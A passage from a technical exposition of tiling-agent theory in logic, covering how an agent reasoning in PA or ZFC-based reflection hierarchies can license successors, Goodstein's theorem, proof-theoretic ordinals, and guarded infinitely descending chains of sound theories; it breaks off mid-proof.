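Suppose the reservoir has another outlet, which opens if a program searching all PA-proofs finds a contradiction. The successor can prove that this outlet will eventually open, so it may count on the outlet to drain the water. The parent can prove that the outlet will stay shut forever. If the parent had checked only that the successor's theory was consistent, it would have found nothing wrong.

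Part of the lemma still holds. If T proves that S is consistent, and S contains basic arithmetic, then T proves every Π1 theorem of S. Suppose S proves "for all n, P(n)", where a computer can check P for each number. T proves that if some n were a counterexample, S would prove this by calculation and so be inconsistent. Since T also proves that S is consistent, T proves "for all n, P(n)". Any theorem of the successor that the parent lacks therefore cannot be Π1. An example is "some number codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1".

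None of this helps an agent that starts with PA and wants to move to PA+1, because PA does not even prove that PA+1 is consistent.

### The case for accepting soundness without a proof

The designers already trust PA, so they should also believe the axioms that PA+1 adds, which amount only to the claim that whatever PA proves is true. They accept these axioms without a proof in PA. This suggests giving the agent, alongside its axioms, a rule that lets it accept the soundness schema for any theory it has already accepted. The agent would then reach PA+1 by following the rule, and the containment lemma would not apply because PA would not have to prove anything about PA+1.

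*Predicativity beyond Γ_0* (Weaver, 2005) gives a general argument that a rational reasoner should be able to take such steps. Its subject is predicativism, the view that one may speak only of sets built up from below. Feferman and Kurt Schütte had independently argued that a predicativist can prove orderings of every length below a certain ordinal Γ0 to be well-orderings, but not one of length Γ0. Weaver objects to any such exact limit. Suppose we could show that a rational actor would accept every statement in some set. Then the actor should be able to see this too and go further, for instance by asserting that the statements are consistent. So the set did not contain everything the actor would accept.

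Weaver lists several ways an actor might avoid this conclusion. A finitist might not recognise an infinite set of statements as legitimate, or the actor's language might be unable to express consistency. The actor might also see that every statement in the set has a proof he would accept, yet be unable to accept them all on that basis. Weaver finds it hard to imagine a plausible set of beliefs that would stop someone there.

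The same paper applies the argument to a rule much like the one proposed for the agent. In the systems that Feferman studied, building on an idea of Kreisel's, the reasoner has a theory for each notation. The rule applies to one notation at a time: once he has proved that a notation a names an ordinal, he may accept whatever the theory at a proves. The general principle is a single statement, "for every a, if a names an ordinal, then whatever the theory at a proves is true". With the rule, the reasoner reaches every ordinal below Γ0. With the principle, he can prove that a standard notation for Γ0 names an ordinal. Weaver sees no reason why someone entitled to every application of the rule should not accept the principle too.

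Philosophers have debated the more basic step, from accepting a theory to accepting its soundness, under the name of the implicit commitment thesis. Walter Dean formulated it in 2015 as the claim that anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory is thereby committed to further statements in the theory's own language that the axioms do not settle. Brauer's *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* argues for it from the notion of mathematical certainty.

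Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, derive the soundness schema from two principles that look much weaker. They suppose that each theory S comes with a collection of commitments and assume the following:

- *Invariance.* If a fast program can convert every proof in S into a proof of the same sentence in S′, and a very weak arithmetic can prove this, then the commitments of S are also commitments of S′.
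- *Reflection.* If the same weak arithmetic proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of S, then "for all x, φ(x)" is a commitment of S.

The derivation uses the fact that S proves each instance of its own soundness. For any particular numbers p and x, consider the sentence "if p codes an S-proof of φ(x), then φ(x)". If p does not code such a proof, S proves this by calculation. If p does code one, S proves φ(x) by that proof. Either way, S proves the sentence. Let S′ be S with all these sentences, for every p and x, as extra axioms. S′ has the same theorems as S, and a fast program can convert its proofs into S-proofs. By the reflection principle, S′ is committed to the general statement "for all p and x, if p codes an S-proof of φ(x), then φ(x)", and by invariance so is S. This is the soundness schema for S.

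The consequences of S and its soundness schema already satisfy both principles, so the principles require nothing more. By repeating the operation, Łełyk and Nicolai obtain at least every stage of the progression below ω², and they conjecture that the method reaches at least ω^ω.

Neither principle strengthens PA on its own. Invariance alone allows a theory's commitments to be just its theorems, and the general statements that the reflection principle alone yields for PA are already theorems of PA. When the two are combined, the reflection principle turns the extra axioms of S′ into one general statement, and invariance carries that statement back to S. Together they lead from infinitely many separate theorems to a single general statement. PA cannot take this step for the Goodstein sequences, and the licensing argument requires it. Someone who doubts that accepting PA commits one to its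 soundness has to reject at least one of the principles, so the derivation mainly shows what the disagreement is about.

### Why the commitment is in dispute

Dean formulated the thesis to criticise it. Nicolai and Piazza's *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* (2019) sets out his examples. William Tait held that finitist mathematics is exactly what can be proved in primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory weaker than PA that allows induction only for formulas without quantifiers. Daniel Isaacson held that PA captures the arithmetical truths one can perceive from a grasp of the structure of the numbers, and that truths such as Goodstein's theorem involve hidden higher-order concepts. Each has a coherent reason to accept his theory and nothing beyond it, a position Dean calls epistemically stable.

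Tait's finitist would have to accept all of PA if committed to the soundness schema for elementary arithmetic. For each particular m, this weak theory can prove that if φ(0) holds and φ(n+1) always follows from φ(n), then φ(m) holds, by applying the second assumption m times. The soundness schema turns these separate theorems into a statement about all m, which is full induction. Nicolai and Piazza add a more extreme case. Edward Nelson doubted even that exponentiation is defined for all numbers. Adding the soundness schema for pure logic, with no arithmetical axioms, to a very weak arithmetic that suits his doubts also yields PA.

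Nicolai and Piazza conclude that the thesis should be read differently. In their view, everyone who accepts a theory is committed to a fixed core, which includes the claim that its axioms are true and the usual rules for the truth of compound sentences. Further commitments depend on the person's reasons for accepting the theory. The core uses the word "true", which the original theory lacks, but it proves no new sentence of arithmetic. Whether an agent that accepts PA should go on to PA+1 would therefore depend on its reasons for accepting PA, and a program that merely has PA's axioms in its code has no such reasons.

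Halbach is more sceptical and suspects that implicit commitment is a delusion. In his lecture *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (2026), he suggests that people who claim to have found the commitment within a theory bring in something extra, such as a theory of truth or a structure that satisfies the axioms. They use it to build an informal soundness proof and then forget that they used it.

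The same lecture gives examples that matter for any agent following a rule. If the agent started from PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", accepting that theory's consistency would lead it into a contradiction. Dean avoids such cases by restricting the thesis to theories that meet a condition stronger than consistency. Halbach objects that a person must be able to tell whether a theory meets the condition, and no program can tell in general whether a theory is even consistent.

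One may reply that no sensible person would accept that theory, so Halbach looks for more reasonable examples. One starts from PA and adds a predicate for truth that also applies to sentences containing the predicate itself. The axioms say that the negation of a sentence is true exactly when the sentence is not, and they treat "and" and "for all" in the same way. This theory proves no arithmetical sentences that PA does not already prove. One then adds the statement that everything the theory proves is true, and repeats this step with each resulting theory. After any finite number of rounds, all the arithmetical theorems are still true. The same holds for the union of all these theories, but applying one more round to the union gives a contradiction.

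Starting from PA and adding only its soundness schema carries no such danger, because every theory at a genuine notation is sound. But the example shows that the rule of accepting a theory's soundness whenever one accepts the theory is safe only for some starting theories. The designers have to choose the starting theory, and applying the rule won't reveal a bad choice.

### What a program gains by following the rule

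Suppose the designers build an agent that starts with PA and, whenever it accepts a theory, also accepts that theory's soundness schema. A program can carry out this rule, so running the agent's code and recording the axioms as they appear lists every axiom the agent will ever accept. Let U be the theory with all these axioms. For this rule, U is PA+ω, since the agent reaches every PA+n and never goes beyond them.

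A better rule gives a stronger U. The agent might move to the theory at a notation only after proving that the notation names an ordinal, as Feferman's predicativist does. Halbach notes that an agent that starts from PA under such a restriction can pass through at least all the levels below ε0. A program still applies the rule, so U is still a single theory with listable axioms. By Löb's theorem, if U is consistent, it does not prove its own soundness schema.

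For each sentence that U proves, U also proves that it does so, but it lacks the general step from "U proves φ" to φ. Weaver found it hard to believe that a reasoner could be in this position, but by Löb's theorem, every consistent program of this kind is. If the designers added a line of code telling the agent to accept the soundness schema for everything it will ever accept, the schema would be among the axioms of U, and U would be inconsistent.

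Weaver may still be right about people, if no program lists what a person would accept. An agent could also escape the argument if its new axioms came from outside, for example from designers who examined each step before approving it. The designers would then be licensing the successors, rather than the agent itself.

Now suppose the agent has reached PA+3 and considers building a successor that follows the same rule. The successor will eventually act on proofs in PA+4, PA+5 and every later theory, so the parent must prove the soundness schema for U. By the containment lemma, any theory that proves this schema contains all of U. No PA+n contains all of U, so the parent cannot prove the schema at PA+3 or at any higher level.

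The designers could instead exempt such successors from the requirement of proof. They can see from outside that if PA is sound, so is every PA+n. A line of agents, each using a theory one step stronger than its parent's, would therefore act only on true statements and would never have to end. But the exemption would cover only successors built to the pattern the designers had checked. A successor with a new design would still need a license, and the parent could not prove the necessary schema.

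An exemption of this kind also makes the climb unnecessary. The designers could give the first agent U and exempt successors that also use U. Every agent in the line would then start with all the strength that the climbing agents would ever reach.

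## Moving down the progression, one level for each successor

An agent using PA+1 can license a successor that uses PA, and Fallenstein and Soares extend this to a series of successors. Their base theory T0 is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove everything that PA proves. Each later theory adds the soundness schema for the one before, so T7 is seven levels above the base.

Suppose the first agent uses T7 and considers a rewrite whose new version accepts only proofs in T6. T7 proves that whatever T6 proves is true, so the agent can conclude that any action the new version takes based on a proof is at least as good as the fallback, and it licenses the rewrite. The new version can move to T5 by the same argument, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent uses T0, which does not prove the soundness of any theory in the sequence. It can still check proofs and act on them, but it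 cannot justify another rewrite in the same way.

Leaving the code unchanged also counts as choosing a successor, so an agent can use up the seven steps without ever redesigning itself. T7 does not prove its own soundness, so an agent at T7 that merely waits must still drop to T6 to approve what it leaves running. The seven steps limit the number of generations but not the number of machines in each. An agent at T7 can build a thousand assistants at T6, and each of them can build a thousand more at T5.

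An agent at T+α can use the argument from soundness to license a successor at T+β only if β is below α. The successor can be more than one level down. An agent at T+7 can build one at T+2 directly, but that successor has only two levels left. Every line of successors built this way ends, because a strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

### An agent that starts at T+ω

An agent using T+ω can have only a finite line of successors, even though infinitely many levels lie below it. No level lies directly below ω, so the first successor must use T+n for some particular number n, and at most n more can follow. The length of the line has no fixed limit until the agent chooses n.

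The agent also cannot leave the choice of n to its successor. Suppose it wanted to build a machine that would read n from a sensor and then use T+n. For each particular n, T+ω proves that any act T+n proves safe is safe. But to license this machine, the agent would have to prove in T+ω a single statement covering every n. T+ω also proves that each of its own theorems is a theorem of some T+n, so it would then prove the soundness of its own proofs of safety. By Löb's theorem, it would prove every act safe.

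An agent at T+ω+1 can build the machine with the sensor because its axioms include the soundness schema for T+ω, which contains every T+n. Agents at higher levels can postpone the choice of a finite number more times. An agent at T+ω·2 must first choose some T+ω+n for its successor. The line can then take n steps down to T+ω, where the agent chooses a new finite number. An agent at T+ω² can choose how many times its successors will be able to make such a choice. Each line still reaches T after finitely many steps.

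### What a successor can no longer prove

Each step down also loses theorems. T+7 proves that T+6 is consistent and T+6 does not, so the successor lacks at least that theorem. The last step, from PA+1 to PA, loses the theorem Reuben Goodstein published in 1944, which is about ordinary numbers and does not appear to involve proofs.

To form a Goodstein sequence, write the starting number in base 2, and write the exponents in base 2 as well, and any exponents within those. Replace every 2 by 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in base 3 in the same thorough way, replace every 3 by 4, subtract 1, and continue. From 3 the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. From 4 it begins like this:

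| Base | Number | Written out in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2^2 | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |
| 7 | 109 | 2·7² + 7 + 4 | ω²·2 + ω + 4 |

The numbers keep rising for a very long time. The sequence from 4 reaches 0 only when the base is 3·2^402653211 − 1, a number with more than 121 million digits.

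The last column shows why the sequence reaches 0. Replacing the base with ω gives an ordinal that stays the same when the base changes and gets smaller when 1 is subtracted. The ordinals therefore fall at every step, and a falling sequence of ordinals must end. Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, traces this argument to Gerhard Gentzen's consistency proof for PA. Goodstein first called his paper "A note on Gentzen's theorem".

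PA can prove that any one of these sequences ends, since it can calculate all the terms, but there is also a much shorter proof. For each starting number, the ordinals stay below some tower ω^(ω^(…)) whose height depends on the number. PA proves that induction works along any one such tower, using more complicated instances of its induction axioms for taller towers. It also proves that such a proof exists for every height, so PA proves "for every m, PA proves that the sequence from m reaches 0". But to cover every m with a single proof by this method, PA would need induction along ε0, the limit of all the towers.

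Gentzen's work shows why PA cannot prove that every computable decreasing sequence of ordinals below ε0 ends. He assigned an ordinal below ε0 to each proof in PA and gave a procedure that turns any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating the procedure would produce a computable sequence that decreases forever, so if no such sequence exists, PA has no proof of a contradiction. If PA could prove that these sequences always end, it would therefore prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. To extend the result to Goodstein sequences, Rathjen inserts extra terms into an arbitrary decreasing sequence so that it decreases slowly enough for a Goodstein sequence, whose base grows by only 1 at each step, to keep pace with it.

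PA+1 proves Goodstein's theorem using a single instance of the soundness schema. In a more general version of the theorem, the base may rise by any amounts that a program built from loops of known length can compute. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) states that PA proves this version equivalent to the 1-consistency of PA, the part of PA's soundness which says that PA proves no false Σ1 sentence. A successor at PA therefore loses both the general theorem and this part of its parent's trust in PA.

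The same loss affects what the successor can prove about running times. *Slow Reflection* (Freund 2016) uses a family of functions that starts with F_0(x) = x + 1. Each next function applies the previous one x + 1 times to x, so F_1(x) is 2x + 1 and F_2(x) is 2^(x+1)·(x+1) − 1. At a limit ordinal, the function takes its value at x from an earlier member of the family, and uses later members as x grows. F_ε0 outgrows every function computed by a program that PA can prove always halts. F_ε0 can also be computed by a program that halts on every input, but PA does not prove that this program always halts. PA can prove it if we add the statement that PA is sound for Π2 sentences.

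A successor at PA therefore could not itself approve its parent's plan to rely on the reservoir's Goodstein outlet for every future reading.

### Measuring the loss

The *proof-theoretic ordinal* of a theory is the first ordinal, in a standard notation, along which the theory does not prove that induction works for every property. PA proves induction along each ordinal below ε0 but not along ε0 itself, so its proof-theoretic ordinal is ε0. Rathjen defines ε0 as the least ordinal β for which ω^β = β. The next ordinals with this property are ε1, ε2 and so on.

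Adding the soundness schema for PA has the same effect as adding induction along ε0, a result that goes back to Kreisel and Azriel Lévy in 1968. PA+1 can therefore prove induction along every ordinal below ε1, and its proof-theoretic ordinal is ε1. PA+7 has ε7, and PA+ω has ε_ω, the limit of the ε_n. In a line of seven successors from PA+7, the theories have ordinals ε6, ε5 and so on down to ε0.

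This measure is coarser than Walsh's, which counts iterations of consistency and gives PA + Con(PA) the ordinal ε0·2. Here PA + Con(PA) still has the ordinal ε0, because adding a true Π1 sentence does not lengthen the orderings along which a theory can prove induction.

### Passing theorems on

The parent can reduce the loss by giving the successor some of the parent's theorems as axioms. Let G be Goodstein's theorem, and suppose an agent at PA+1 has proved it. The agent can then license a successor that uses PA with G as an extra axiom. If that theory proves Safe(b), then PA proves "if G, then Safe(b)". The parent trusts PA, so it can conclude that if G holds then b is safe. Since it has already proved G, it can conclude that b is safe. The parent can pass on any finite list of its theorems in the same way.

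The list can even include a statement of trust, such as "for every b, if PA proves Safe(b), then b is safe", which is a single theorem of PA+1. A successor that has this sentence as an axiom can license a further successor that uses PA. The parent can also prove the corresponding sentence about PA with this axiom added, then the one about the resulting theory, and so on for any finite number of rounds. An agent only one level above PA can therefore start a line of any finite length if each successor trusts the next only about safety. The figure of seven in Fallenstein and Soares's example counts whole levels, and finer steps allow more successors. The line is still finite, because each successor has a weaker theory than its parent and the line ends at PA.

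No finite list of PA+1's theorems gives the successor all of them. If PA plus the theorems on such a list proved everything PA+1 proves, that theory would prove its own consistency, since PA+1 proves it consistent. The parent must also choose the list before it knows what its successor will need.

### How good a finite budget could be

The best argument for accepting a finite number of levels is that the number can be enormous and still easy to specify. To use T+n, an agent needs only the number n and a way to check that a given soundness axiom concerns a level below n. Writing 10^100 takes a few characters. An agent that started at T+10^100 and moved down a trillion levels every second would reach T after about 10^88 seconds, and the universe is only about 4·10^17 seconds old.

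Infinite ordinals allow even more successors. An agent at T+ω^ω could take its successors' levels from the last column of the Goodstein table. The first would use T+ω²·2+ω·2+2, the next T+ω²·2+ω·2+1, and so on. The line would end only when the Goodstein sequence starting at 4 reached 0, so the number of successors would have more than 121 million digits.

The designers need to accept little beyond what they already do. Their trust in PA already supports trust in every PA+n and in the theories at standard notations for ordinals such as ω^ω. For the version that starts from ZFC, Fallenstein and Soares note that every Tn is consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal. Such a cardinal is a very large infinite set, and mathematicians commonly assume one exists to prove ZFC consistent.

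Fallenstein and Soares nevertheless write that the solution "does not seem particularly satisfactory", and they call it undesirable that an agent can move only to weaker theories, though they do not argue the point at length. In practice, the line is unlikely to run out if the designers choose a high enough starting level. If they choose too low a level, the agents cannot correct the mistake, and only someone outside the line can extend it. For example, an agent at T+3 that finds it will need ten more generations cannot license a successor at T+10.

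With a large budget of levels, most of the lost theorems also matter little in practice. Moving from T+10^100 to the level below means losing the claim that the lower theory is sound, and the safety of a reservoir is unlikely to depend on that claim. The losses that affect ordinary reasoning about programs come near the bottom, where the successor loses theorems like Goodstein's.

No budget solves the problem of agents at the same level. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that may perform some act once it has verified a sentence A. The machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same system and reports when it has proved A. Although the machine knows exactly how the assistant reasons, it can conclude from the report only that A is provable, and it cannot infer A from that. It has to obtain the proof and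 check every line, even though it knows the check will succeed.

A machine at T+7 can act on the reports of an assistant it built at T+6, but the assistant cannot act on the machine's reports. Checking the machine's proof does not always help, since the proof may use axioms that the assistant lacks. If two agents are both at T+7, neither can rely on the other's reports. No choice of levels lets two agents trust each other, because each would have to be above the other.

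Weaver considers changing the rule of action to help with the assistant's report, so that wherever the machine may act on A, it may also act on "the system proves A". This works for a single sentence but fails when the machine needs a general claim. Suppose the machine reasons in PA and may act once it has verified that every Goodstein sequence ends. It can prove that, for each starting number, PA proves the sequence ends. But this proves neither the general claim nor that PA proves the general claim, so the machine still may not act under the wider rule.

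A line of agents eventually ends because each successor's level must be lower than its parent's and every progression built upwards from T has a lowest level. A sequence of theories with no lowest level would not impose that limit.

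## Reversing the chain so that it has no lowest member

A line of successors that moves down the ascending progression has to stop at PA because the progression starts there. Suppose we index the theories in the other direction, so that R0 vouches for R1, R1 vouches for R2, and so on without end:

Rn is PA together with the soundness schema for R(n+1), for every n.

An agent using R0 could license a successor using R1, which could license one using R2, and so on, since the chain has no last theory. Every agent in the line would have all of PA's axioms.

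This definition never reaches a theory we already know, because the axioms of R0 mention R1, whose axioms mention R2, and so on. The diagonal lemma solves this as it did for Turing's progressions, by supplying a single formula A(n, x), read as "x is an axiom of the nth theory". PA proves that A(n, x) holds exactly when x is an axiom of PA or an instance of the soundness schema for the theory whose axioms satisfy A(n+1, …). A program can then list the axioms of R0 without first listing those of R1, because it only has to write out sentences such as "for every x, if R1 proves φ of x, then φ holds of x", where "R1" abbreviates the formula A with the number 1 filled in.

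### How the plain reversal collapses

The theories in this chain differ only in their indices, and that makes them inconsistent. If there were a proof of a contradiction in R0, raising every index in it by one, so that R1 becomes R2 and so on, should give a proof of a contradiction in R1. R0 can formalize this argument, and it also proves that R1 is consistent. It could therefore prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent.

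In arithmetic, however, an index is just a number, and numbers occur in formulas for other reasons too, so "raise every index" is not yet an exact instruction for an arbitrary proof. It is exact for the short proof by which each theory shows that the next is consistent, and the argument needs only that proof. Let J be the sentence "some theory in the chain is consistent".

1. R0 proves that R1 is consistent, using the instance of the schema for 0 = 1. Raising the indices by one gives a proof in R1 that R2 is consistent, and the same works at every later index. PA can verify this, so PA proves "for every n, Rn proves that R(n+1) is consistent".
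2. A theory that proves R(n+1) consistent also proves J. So PA proves that every Rn proves J.
3. Now reason in PA with J as an extra axiom. By J, some Rn is consistent. This Rn contains PA and proves J, so it proves everything that follows from PA and J. Hence PA with J is consistent.
4. PA with J has now proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.
5. Every Rn contains PA and proves J, so every Rn is inconsistent.

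The proof uses the soundness schema only for 0 = 1, so a chain in which each theory asserted only the consistency of the next would collapse in the same way. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies*, credit the general fact to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. If a program can list an infinite sequence of consistent theories that all contain PA, then PA cannot prove the single statement that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent, though it may prove this for each theory separately.

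The short proof of Feferman's completeness theorem by Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger gives another way to see why the chain fails. They showed that repeating the soundness schema along an ordering proves induction along it, even if the ordering is not a well-ordering. The plain reversal orders the natural numbers backwards, so the points below n are n+1, n+2 and so on. Induction along this ordering is false. If no number has a certain property, then for every n the property fails at n+1, which is below n, so "if it holds at all points below n, it holds at n" is true for every n. Induction would then imply that every number has the property. The theories in the plain reversal therefore prove something that PA refutes.

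### The only solution of the equation

The definition of Rn works like an equation with the unknown chain on both sides. Equations can have several solutions, but Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein proved at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in December 2013 that no solution here is better than the one the diagonal lemma produces. *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* (Stiennon 2013) presents their theorem.

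The theorem concerns equations that define each theory in a family as PA plus some extra axioms, which may mention what any theory in the family proves. A solution is a family U of theories whose axioms a program can list. PA must prove that each Ui has the same theorems as PA plus the extra axioms the equation gives for it, where "proves" in those axioms refers to U. Let E be the sentence that Ui and Vi have the same theorems for every i. The theorem states that if U and V solve the same equation, then PA proves E.

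1. Suppose PA proves E. Every theory in both families contains PA, so every one of them proves E.
2. Consider an extra axiom of Vi. It mentions provability in the theories of V. Ui proves the corresponding sentence about the theories of U.
3. Ui also proves E, which makes the two notions of provability equivalent, so Ui proves the axiom of Vi as well.
4. So Ui proves everything that Vi proves. The same argument with U and V exchanged gives the converse, so E holds.
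5. PA can carry out steps 1 to 4, so it proves "if PA proves E, then E". By Löb's theorem, PA proves E.

Stiennon calls the third step the "shadiest". It relies on an ordinary fact of logic, which PA can prove. If a theory proves two formulas equivalent, replacing one with the other inside a larger formula doesn't change whether the theory proves the larger formula.

The proof of uniqueness uses Löb's theorem because the reversed chain has no lowest member from which induction could start. If the extra axioms of each theory mentioned only theories lower in some well-ordering, induction from the bottom would prove uniqueness instead.

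Now let every Un be PA plus the axiom 0 = 1, which proves every sentence. The equation for the plain reversal requires Un to have the same theorems as PA with the soundness schema for U(n+1). Since U(n+1) proves every sentence φ, the schema yields every φ, and both theories prove everything. PA can prove all this, so this family solves the equation. By the theorem it is the only solution, so no other way of writing the definition can make the chain consistent.

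Stiennon's second solution may be more illuminating. It puts the same theory, PA plus that theory's own soundness schema, at every place in the chain. This also satisfies the equation, so the theory has the same theorems as every Rn. The plain reversal is therefore only a longer description of a theory that includes its own soundness schema.

The uniqueness theorem implies Löb's theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Then T satisfies an equation that includes this sentence among the axioms of T, and T with φ added satisfies the same equation. By uniqueness, the two theories have the same theorems, so T proves φ.

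### A guard that each theory can check

Marcello Herreshoff found a way to repair the chain, which he and Yudkowsky presented in their paper on tiling agents. Each theory trusts the next only on a condition. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF". ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and Gödel proved that if ZF is consistent then so is ZFC. The new chain is D0, D1, D2 and so on:

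D(n) is PA plus, for every formula φ(x), the axiom "if ψ(n), then for every x, if D(n+1) proves φ of x, then φ holds of x".

The axioms of Dn assert the soundness of D(n+1) only on the condition ψ(n). For any particular number n, PA can decide ψ(n) by calculation, and if ZF is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n. Since Dn contains PA, it then proves ψ(n), and so proves the full soundness schema for D(n+1) without the condition.

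PA can prove ψ(n) for each particular n, but it can't prove the single statement "for every n, ψ(n)". That statement is Con(ZF), and ZF proves everything that PA proves, so if PA proved Con(ZF), ZF would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF can't do that if it is consistent.

This stops the shifting argument at its first step. In the plain reversal, raising the indices turned the proof in R0 that R1 is consistent into a proof in R1 that R2 is consistent. In the guarded chain, the proof in D0 includes a calculation showing that 0 does not code a ZF-proof of a contradiction. Raising the indices turns this into the claim that 1 does not code one, which needs a separate calculation. All of these calculations succeed if ZF is consistent, but PA has no single proof that they all do. It proves only "for every n, if ψ(n), then Dn proves that D(n+1) is consistent".

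Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, notes that a related chain has the same gap and that the gap is unavoidable. If PA could prove that every theory in that chain proves the next consistent, a Löbian argument would show that the first theory is inconsistent.

The uniqueness theorem still applies to the guarded definition, so the definition determines one chain. This now helps us, because the family in which every theory proves everything is no longer a solution. For it to be a solution, PA would have to prove that every Dn proves a contradiction if D(n+1) does, and PA can prove this only where the guard holds.

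### What would happen if the guard failed at 3

Suppose that 3 coded a proof of a contradiction in ZF, and that 0, 1 and 2 did not. (No real coding would give a proof such a small code.) Each extra axiom of D3 would then begin with a condition that PA can refute by calculation, so D3 would have the same theorems as PA.

The guard of D2 would hold, so D2 would be PA with the soundness schema for D3. PA could prove that D3 has the same theorems as PA, so that schema would be equivalent to the soundness schema for PA, and D2 would be PA+1. By the same reasoning, D1 would be PA+2 and D0 would be PA+3.

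| Theory | Does the guard hold? | Same theorems as |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | yes | PA+3 |
| D1 | yes | PA+2 |
| D2 | yes | PA+1 |
| D3 | no | PA |

D4 might begin another such stretch, but this would not help the agents above it, because D3 does not trust D4. An agent that started at D0 would therefore have three steps left, the same as an agent at PA+3.

If the guard first failed at a billion, D0 would be PA+1,000,000,000. An agent at D0 can check the guard for as many numbers as it likes, but each successful check shows only that the chain below D0 is longer than the agent had established. No finite amount of checking can show that the chain has no lowest member.

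### Why the guarded chain is consistent

The consistency proof builds on the imagined case. If the guard fails anywhere, D0 is one of the theories PA+n, which are all consistent. The rest of the proof, which starts inside ZF, turns this into an argument that works when the guard never fails.

1. Suppose ZF is inconsistent. Then some number codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Let n be the least such number.
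2. Dn has the same theorems as PA, D(n−1) the same as PA+1, and so on up to D0, which has the same theorems as PA+n.
3. ZF proves that PA+k is consistent for every k, because ZF can define which sentences are true of the natural numbers and prove that the axioms of every PA+k are among them. So D0 is consistent.

ZF therefore proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then D0 is consistent", or equivalently, "if D0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". The remaining steps take place outside ZF.

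4. Suppose D0 is inconsistent. Then some number codes a proof of a contradiction in D0, and ZF can verify this by calculation. So ZF proves that D0 is inconsistent.
5. With the sentence above, ZF then proves that ZF is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF is inconsistent.

So if ZF is consistent, D0 is too. By the containment lemma, D0 proves every theorem of the later theories, and they are therefore consistent as well.

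The supposition in step 1 occurs only in an argument that ZF formalizes, so nobody has to believe that ZF is inconsistent to follow this proof, though the designers do have to believe that it is consistent. The argument uses the strength of ZF only in step 3, so they could replace ZF in the guard with any consistent theory that contains PA and proves, in a single statement, that every PA+k is consistent. Designers who trust the ascending progression but have doubts about set theory could use PA+ω+1, for example.

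The proof establishes that the theories are consistent, but not that they are sound.

### An earlier chain of the same kind

The Dutch logician Albert Visser had already constructed such a chain a quarter of a century before Herreshoff. Łełyk and Walsh restate his theorem that there is a computable sequence of consistent theories containing PA, each proving every instance of the soundness schema for the next. Their own version starts from a weaker arithmetic and uses a slightly different guard, under which the nth theory asserts the soundness of the next if no number up to n codes a ZF-proof of a contradiction. If the guard ever failed, all later theories would stay at the base theory and no new stretch of the chain would begin. They too prove consistency by supposing, inside ZF, that a contradiction exists and looking at the first one.

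Visser (1988), in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, studies the logic of such chains without considering agents. He contrasts them with the ascending progressions that Feferman studied. Ascending hierarchies concern what is already implicit in mathematical reasoning, and can be pictured as developing over time as a reasoner keeps reflecting. Descending hierarchies "rest on presumption", because in each theory we claim to know that the next is sound, and in that next theory we make the same kind of claim about the one after it. Visser calls the theories "thoroughly ungrounded" and offers his paper as a case study of ungroundedness.

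If the person choosing the first agent's axioms accepts PA, they have a reason to accept PA+1, whatever one thinks of the disputes over implicit commitment, because the added axioms concern a theory they already trust. They have no such reason to accept D0, because its extra axioms concern D1, which nobody has any prior reason to trust and whose own extra axioms concern D2. The consistency proof shows that these extra axioms don't lead to a contradiction, but that alone is no reason to think them true.

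No one has found a chain of this kind among theories that mathematicians use for other purposes, either. Łełyk and Walsh write that the known constructions of descending sequences generally depend on self-reference or other ad hoc tricks. They doubt whether one can define such a sequence from natural theories.

### What the guarded chain gives an agent

An agent at Dn can license a successor at D(n+1) after checking the guard once. The successor can do the same for its own successor, so the line of successors never has to end. This works for goals with any number of quantifiers, because the soundness schema covers every formula.

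Every successor in the chain uses a theory stronger than PA+1. D(n+1) contains PA, and Dn has the soundness schema for D(n+1), so Dn contains PA+1. Since this holds for every n, D(n+1) also contains PA+1, and Dn therefore contains PA+2. Repeating the argument shows that every theory in the chain contains PA+k for every k. Agents that moved down from PA+7 could no longer prove Goodstein's theorem after the last step, but every successor in the guarded chain can prove that the reservoir's Goodstein outlet opens for every reading.

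Each theory is still weaker than the one before it, because Dn proves that D(n+1) is consistent and D(n+1) does not. By Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's account, however, all the theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, whereas in the line from PA+7 it fell from ε7 to ε0. A simple argument in Fallenstein's note on the related chain also applies here, and it gives a slightly weaker conclusion. Each theory contains the next, so the ordinals never rise along the chain. No sequence of ordinals decreases forever, so they can fall only finitely many times and must all be equal from some point on. An agent that starts at that point can have an endless line of successors with the same proof-theoretic ordinal.

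### What D0 proves about its own line

Repeating the soundness schema along an ordering amounts to claiming that the ordering has no endless descent. The guarded chain has an endless descent if ZF is consistent and only finite descents if ZF is inconsistent. As this suggests, the theories in the chain imply that ZF is inconsistent. To prove this, let En be Dn with Con(ZF) as an extra axiom.

1. One instance of the soundness schema in Dn concerns the sentence "ZF is inconsistent". It says that if ψ(n) holds and D(n+1) proves ZF inconsistent, then ZF is inconsistent.
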